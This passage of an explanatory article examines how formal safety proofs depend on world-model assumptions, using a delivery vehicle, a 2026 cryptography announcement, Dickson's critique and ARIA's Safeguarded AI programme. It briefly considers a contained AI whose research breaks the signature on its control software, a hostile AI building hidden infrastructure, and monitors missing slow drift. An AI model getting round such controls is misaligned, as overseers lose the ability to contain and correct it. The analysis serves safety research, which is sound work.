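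Clauses become possible at level 3, where experts audit the causal models in full. An expert can dispute a link such as "rain lowers friction by at most 40%" without rejecting the rest. At level 4, someone proves that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning that it allows everything the physics allows. The remaining assumptions concern the laws themselves and the starting conditions. The starting conditions matter greatly because, even with perfect physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

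At level 5, the proof covers all possible worlds, so it needs no world model. Such a proof can show that a function returns its inputs in ascending order, but not that a vehicle stops before an obstacle, because some possible worlds have no friction. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

### Four groups of clause

An engineer can sort a model's clauses by the evidence that could support them. The table does this for the delivery vehicle.

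| Group | Clauses for the delivery vehicle | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provable of another component | Speed limit; latency of the onboard computer; no other program commands the brakes | Whether the devices match their models |
| Testable before use | Detection range; brake response; accuracy of the equations of motion | Conditions that the tests did not include |
| Observable in operation | Friction; approach speed of obstacles; how close people step out | Changes too fast or too slow for the monitor |
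| Accepted on trust | Compiler and proof checker; security of the signature on software updates | Whether the clause is true |

The first group is growing quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic published theorems about open-source libraries. Developers whose world model assumes that a malformed file cannot crash the program that reads it may now be able to cite one of these theorems to support that assumption, within the theorem's limits.

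A clause's group depends on how fast the condition it describes can change. The brakes wear over months, so a bench test remains useful for weeks. Friction can change within a minute, so an operator who measures it only in the morning has to assume its value in the afternoon.

There can still be reasons for an assumption that is taken on trust. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how experts can supply evidence where data are incomplete, for instance by estimating likelihoods in a structured review or working through possible failures in a tabletop exercise. For formal proofs, it calls for developers to make the assumptions traceable and show that the verified model corresponds to the real system.

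### When a trusted clause turns out to be false

The signature clause in the last row is new. Suppose the delivery vehicle receives software updates by radio. The proof about the controller is useful only while the vehicle runs the verified program, so the vehicle installs an update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The safety case then depends on the assumption that nobody can forge this signature.

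No one has proved outright that any signature scheme in common use is secure against efficient forgery. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could forge signatures efficiently could also solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. This proof is a contract that assumes the problem is hard. The evidence for that assumption is that experts have tried to solve the problem and failed. Monitoring the signatures would not help test it, because a successful forgery passes the same check as a genuine signature.

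On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Any safety case that relied on the affected cryptography therefore contained a false assumption from the start, even if every proof about the software was valid.

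According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rely on different mathematics. These standards include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, whose implementations Amazon and Apple have verified. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. A vehicle manufacturer that uses an older signature scheme therefore cannot find out whether the clause is false, and has to replace the scheme as a precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

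The replacement clause rests on the same kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affects systems in use. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks. How much trust they earn depends on who the attackers are, so decades of failed attempts by people are weaker evidence of security once AI models can find attacks that people missed.

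### The completeness assumption

Each of the four groups contains clauses that somebody has written. The proof also needs the completeness assumption that nothing left out of the model affects the safety property beyond the stated limits. If nobody thought of a variable, no clause covers it and no monitor checks it.

Let W be the set of behaviours that the world model allows. The proof establishes that M ∩ W ⊆ G. Let E′ be the set of behaviours that the real environment can produce, restricted to the model's variables. The theorem applies to the real system only if E′ ⊆ W. The guarantee G must also cover every harm that matters, although it can include only variables in the model.

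These two conditions can fail separately. If a lorry pushes the stationary delivery vehicle into the obstacle, the vehicle's position changes in a way the model rules out, so E′ is not contained in W. If the vehicle instead stops correctly in front of a fire station and blocks the exit, its position and speed match the model. The harm cannot be expressed in the model's vocabulary, so neither the theorem nor a comparison with measurements reveals it.

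Engineers can sometimes estimate how many faults they have missed by comparing two lists. Shih and colleagues obtained fault lists from two AI models, and Claude's 60 feasible faults included 5 of GPT's 10. If GPT's list is a fair sample, Claude found about half of all feasible faults, which implies a total of about 120, with about 55 on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, marking some animals and counting how many of them they catch again. The estimate is too low if both models tend to miss the same faults, which is likely if they were trained on similar texts. It also excludes faults that neither model could produce.

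### Letting unknown influences vary

An engineer can write a clause about an effect without listing its causes. The delivery vehicle usually brakes at 5 m/s² but needs only about 3.4 m/s² to stop within 20 m, so it stays safe if oil, a worn tyre or something nobody has considered reduces its deceleration by up to about 1.6 m/s².

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a set of possible behaviours for each person, which works in the same way. They prefer this because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

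However, someone must still choose the size of the set and the variables it applies to. The allowance of 1.6 m/s² does not cover ice or an influence that delays the sensor's report. If the engineer allows for every possible deceleration down to zero, no controller can guarantee that a moving vehicle stops. A set for human behaviour can also be too large. If it includes everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's answer, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the chatbot could be proved safe only if it gave no answers.

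Harm can escape such a set through many tiny steps. An influence that reduces the brakes' maximum deceleration by 0.001 m/s² per day is well within the daily allowance, but it uses up the whole 1.6 m/s² in less than four and a half years. The clause therefore has to limit the total effect over the vehicle's life as well as the effect on one day.

### Watching for wrong predictions

Another approach is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. If a vehicle repeatedly needs 2 m more than predicted to stop, something is missing from the model, and the operator can take the vehicle off the road before anyone knows the cause. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the plan for a British research programme of the same name, includes such checks as an additional layer of defence. NIST (2026) also favours continuous monitoring and updating for the security of AI systems, based on a mathematical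 proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI.

Updating the model can hide a slow change, though. Suppose the vehicle's braking weakens by 0.1 m/s² each month, and the monitor raises an alarm when a measurement differs from the model by more than 0.3 m/s². If engineers adjust the model to the latest measurements every month, the difference never exceeds 0.1 m/s² and the monitor never raises an alarm. After 17 months, the brakes achieve only 3.3 m/s². The vehicle then needs 20.2 m to stop, but the sensor reports an obstacle at 20 m. Also comparing the measurements with the original 5 m/s² would have raised the alarm in the fourth month.

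A record of trips can miss a rare cause that the model omits. A cause that acts on one trip in 100,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in a record of 1,000 trips. A large fleet helps, because one vehicle's near miss can warn the operators of all the others. This works only if a near miss usually comes before a disaster and the vehicles do not all fail at once. If the harm is irreversible, it may happen the first time the model predicts wrongly.

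Monitoring also cannot detect the harm caused by the vehicle in front of the fire station, because none of the vehicle's predictions is wrong. To detect it, the operator needs a way to receive reports that does not depend on the model's variables, such as a telephone number for complaints.

### Limiting what the system can do

A system with less power needs fewer assumptions. At 5 m/s instead of 10, the delivery vehicle travels 2.5 m before it brakes. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², it needs another 12.5 m, so it stops within 15 m. The lower speed protects against a range of unknown influences on the brakes that would cause a collision at 10 m/s.

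The assumption that a system stays within its world model's limits can also become a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model based on the best current physical theories, which are accurate only in certain domains. They would add to the safety specification a requirement that the system never leaves those domains. A proof that the system meets the specification then also shows that the model continues to apply, but only if somebody knows where those domains end.

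Time limits are less useful than they seem, because a system's effects can outlast it. An AI might design a drug in an hour and then be switched off, while patients take the drug for ten years. The proof would have to cover those ten years too.

Limits on actions also fail if other people can remove them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about AI systems that only answer questions. A user can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next command for a robot and running that command. The developer's proof about the system's text output may still hold, but it does not cover what the robot does. The talk supports verification as one of several safety methods and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it.

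### Putting a probability on model error

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues accounts directly for model error, with ε as an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step. Finding ε is difficult for causes of error that nobody has identified.

One source of evidence is how often similar models have missed something important. A maker of delivery vehicles could count surprises over thousands of deployments, but the developer of the first system of its kind has no such record. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to also represent Knightian uncertainty, where there is no sound basis for assigning a probability. An engineer can then give a range for ε, such as one in a million to one in a thousand. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 99.9% at the low end of this range and 37% at the high end, so a cautious user has to plan for 37%.

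An error rate measured on random plans understates the risk when an AI searches for the best plan. Suppose a model wrongly rates 1 in 1,000 plans as safe and extremely effective. A plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. But if an AI compares 1,000 independent plans and picks the one with the highest rating, there is a 63% chance that at least one misjudged plan is among them, and its inflated rating makes the AI likely to choose it. A verifier that uses the same model will approve the choice. Developers therefore have to measure ε on plans that the AI selected, and measure it again whenever the AI gets better at searching.

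Even a correct probability is less useful when the harm is irreversible. An operator can accept a 1% chance of a dented bumper and pay for the repair. Extinction can't be reversed, so a probability that is acceptable for vehicle damage may be far too high for it, and nobody can check the estimate against past cases.

### When the AI changes its own surroundings

Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that the conditions of use will change, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. This problem extends beyond controllers that break their own assumptions to escape a guarantee, since an AI with no incentive to do so can still change the conditions its proof depends on.

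Suppose an AI recommends routes to drivers, and its proof of safety assumes that at most 500 cars an hour use a narrow street. The street is usually empty, so the AI recommends it, and soon 900 cars an hour arrive. A world model can represent this if it includes the drivers' response to the recommendations. The engineer then looks for a limit on recommendations under which traffic stays below 500, and a monitor can count the cars.

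The response is much harder to model when the outputs are ideas. The set of possible reactions has to include what people will do with an invention that does not exist yet. A monitor detects the reactions only after the idea has spread, when nobody can withdraw it. A value of ε from before the release describes a world without the invention. For example, the safety case for containing an AI might assume that nobody can forge the signature on its control software, but the AI's own research could uncover a cryptographic weakness that makes forgery possible.

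### Dickson's critique

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the most detailed criticism of world models as a basis for proof. It argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. It criticizes both the work of Dalrymple and colleagues and *Provably Safe Systems*, an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

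Dickson starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols, while the guarantees people want are about physical events. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out certain design faults in the program, but it did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

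Dickson then argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google's researchers needed 1,400 terabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. For misinformation, a developer would not know which minds to model, because a reader may forward a chatbot's answer to anyone.

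The argument about simulation proves less than Dickson claims, because a safety proof does not always need a precise prediction. The delivery vehicle's proof assumes that pedestrians walk no faster than 1.5 m/s, and it does not model their brains. Dickson also says that most advocates of the approach expect proofs of a 0% failure rate, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept an upper bound on the probability of harm. The point about misinformation is stronger, because nobody has proposed a similarly simple limit on what readers might do with a text.

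One commenter called the article a straw man because the proposals include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that the machine checks every order against a list requires no biology. But the claim that the machine is safe also depends on a completeness assumption, that the list contains every dangerous sequence. Dickson also quotes a wider goal from Dalrymple and colleagues, a proven limit on the risk from any sequence, and the objection about biology does apply to that goal.

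### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but concluded that engineers can design new systems so that their safety is provable, even though verifying arbitrary systems may be hopeless. The gateway that passes brake commands only from the vehicle's controller is a small example, since engineers can prove a property of that one device instead of inspecting every program.

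Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete formal description of everyday phenomena, and that engineering disciplines have models grounded in it. Another participant in the discussion doubted how much this helps, because engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use measurements and local approximations, with large margins for effects they cannot model. A third answered that good approximations come with knowledge of what they omit. For example, nobody includes the gravity between water molecules when calculating the freezing point, because its effect is known to be negligible. Both descriptions fit parts of engineering. The completeness assumption can be checked by calculation when theory limits the size of an omitted effect. If a model rests on measurements alone, the engineer has evidence of completeness only for conditions like those measured.

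A programmer in the same discussion pointed out that completeness is difficult even without physics. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a remote database server. Each request may be harmless by itself, and only a certain sequence causes the fault. The proof would need a model of every server the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found. By contrast, proving that the program itself behaves as specified requires only the program and its contracts.

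Omohundro then described a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. Software, hardware and cryptography should be designed so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break them. In contract terms, the class of adversaries is the assumption. Omohundro wanted cryptography that is not vulnerable to mathematical attack, and the December announcement shows how hard that is to guarantee. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and expected the risk to be greatest in the years before proven infrastructure is universal.

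Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since passed that level, and Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show what such AI can do for software. Dickson had doubted that AI would improve the models, and not just the proofs, before it was too late. The library proofs do not settle that question, because their world model covers only a processor and an operating system that people designed and documented.

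### Where the work has gone since

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas described here. The programme began in 2024 to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers", systems that let it act only with mathematical safety guarantees. Ammann, who directs the programme, judges in the revised plan that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI also progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

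Cybersecurity suits the method because much of the environment is software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project ARIA now funds. Its researchers are building software, with computer-checked proofs, that runs language models for many customers at once. They want to prevent one customer's queries from leaking to another who shares a graphics processor, and to stop attackers from shutting the service down. These guarantees cover the service that delivers a model's answers, not whether acting on an answer is safe.

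The June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving also concerns the infrastructure on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the survey's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It describes verified properties as holding "under all possible conditions", but this is true only of the conditions that the model includes. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* more carefully states that proofs give assurance that a program meets its specification, but none that the specification matches the world.

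Ammann also expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds research on tools that help people find hidden assumptions, counterexamples and unusual cases. It also plans to move on from software to power grids, transport and medical devices, and to scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. Because the causes in these scientific models are often uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check the models for consistency instead of correctness. An epidemic model could pass that check and still omit a route of infection.
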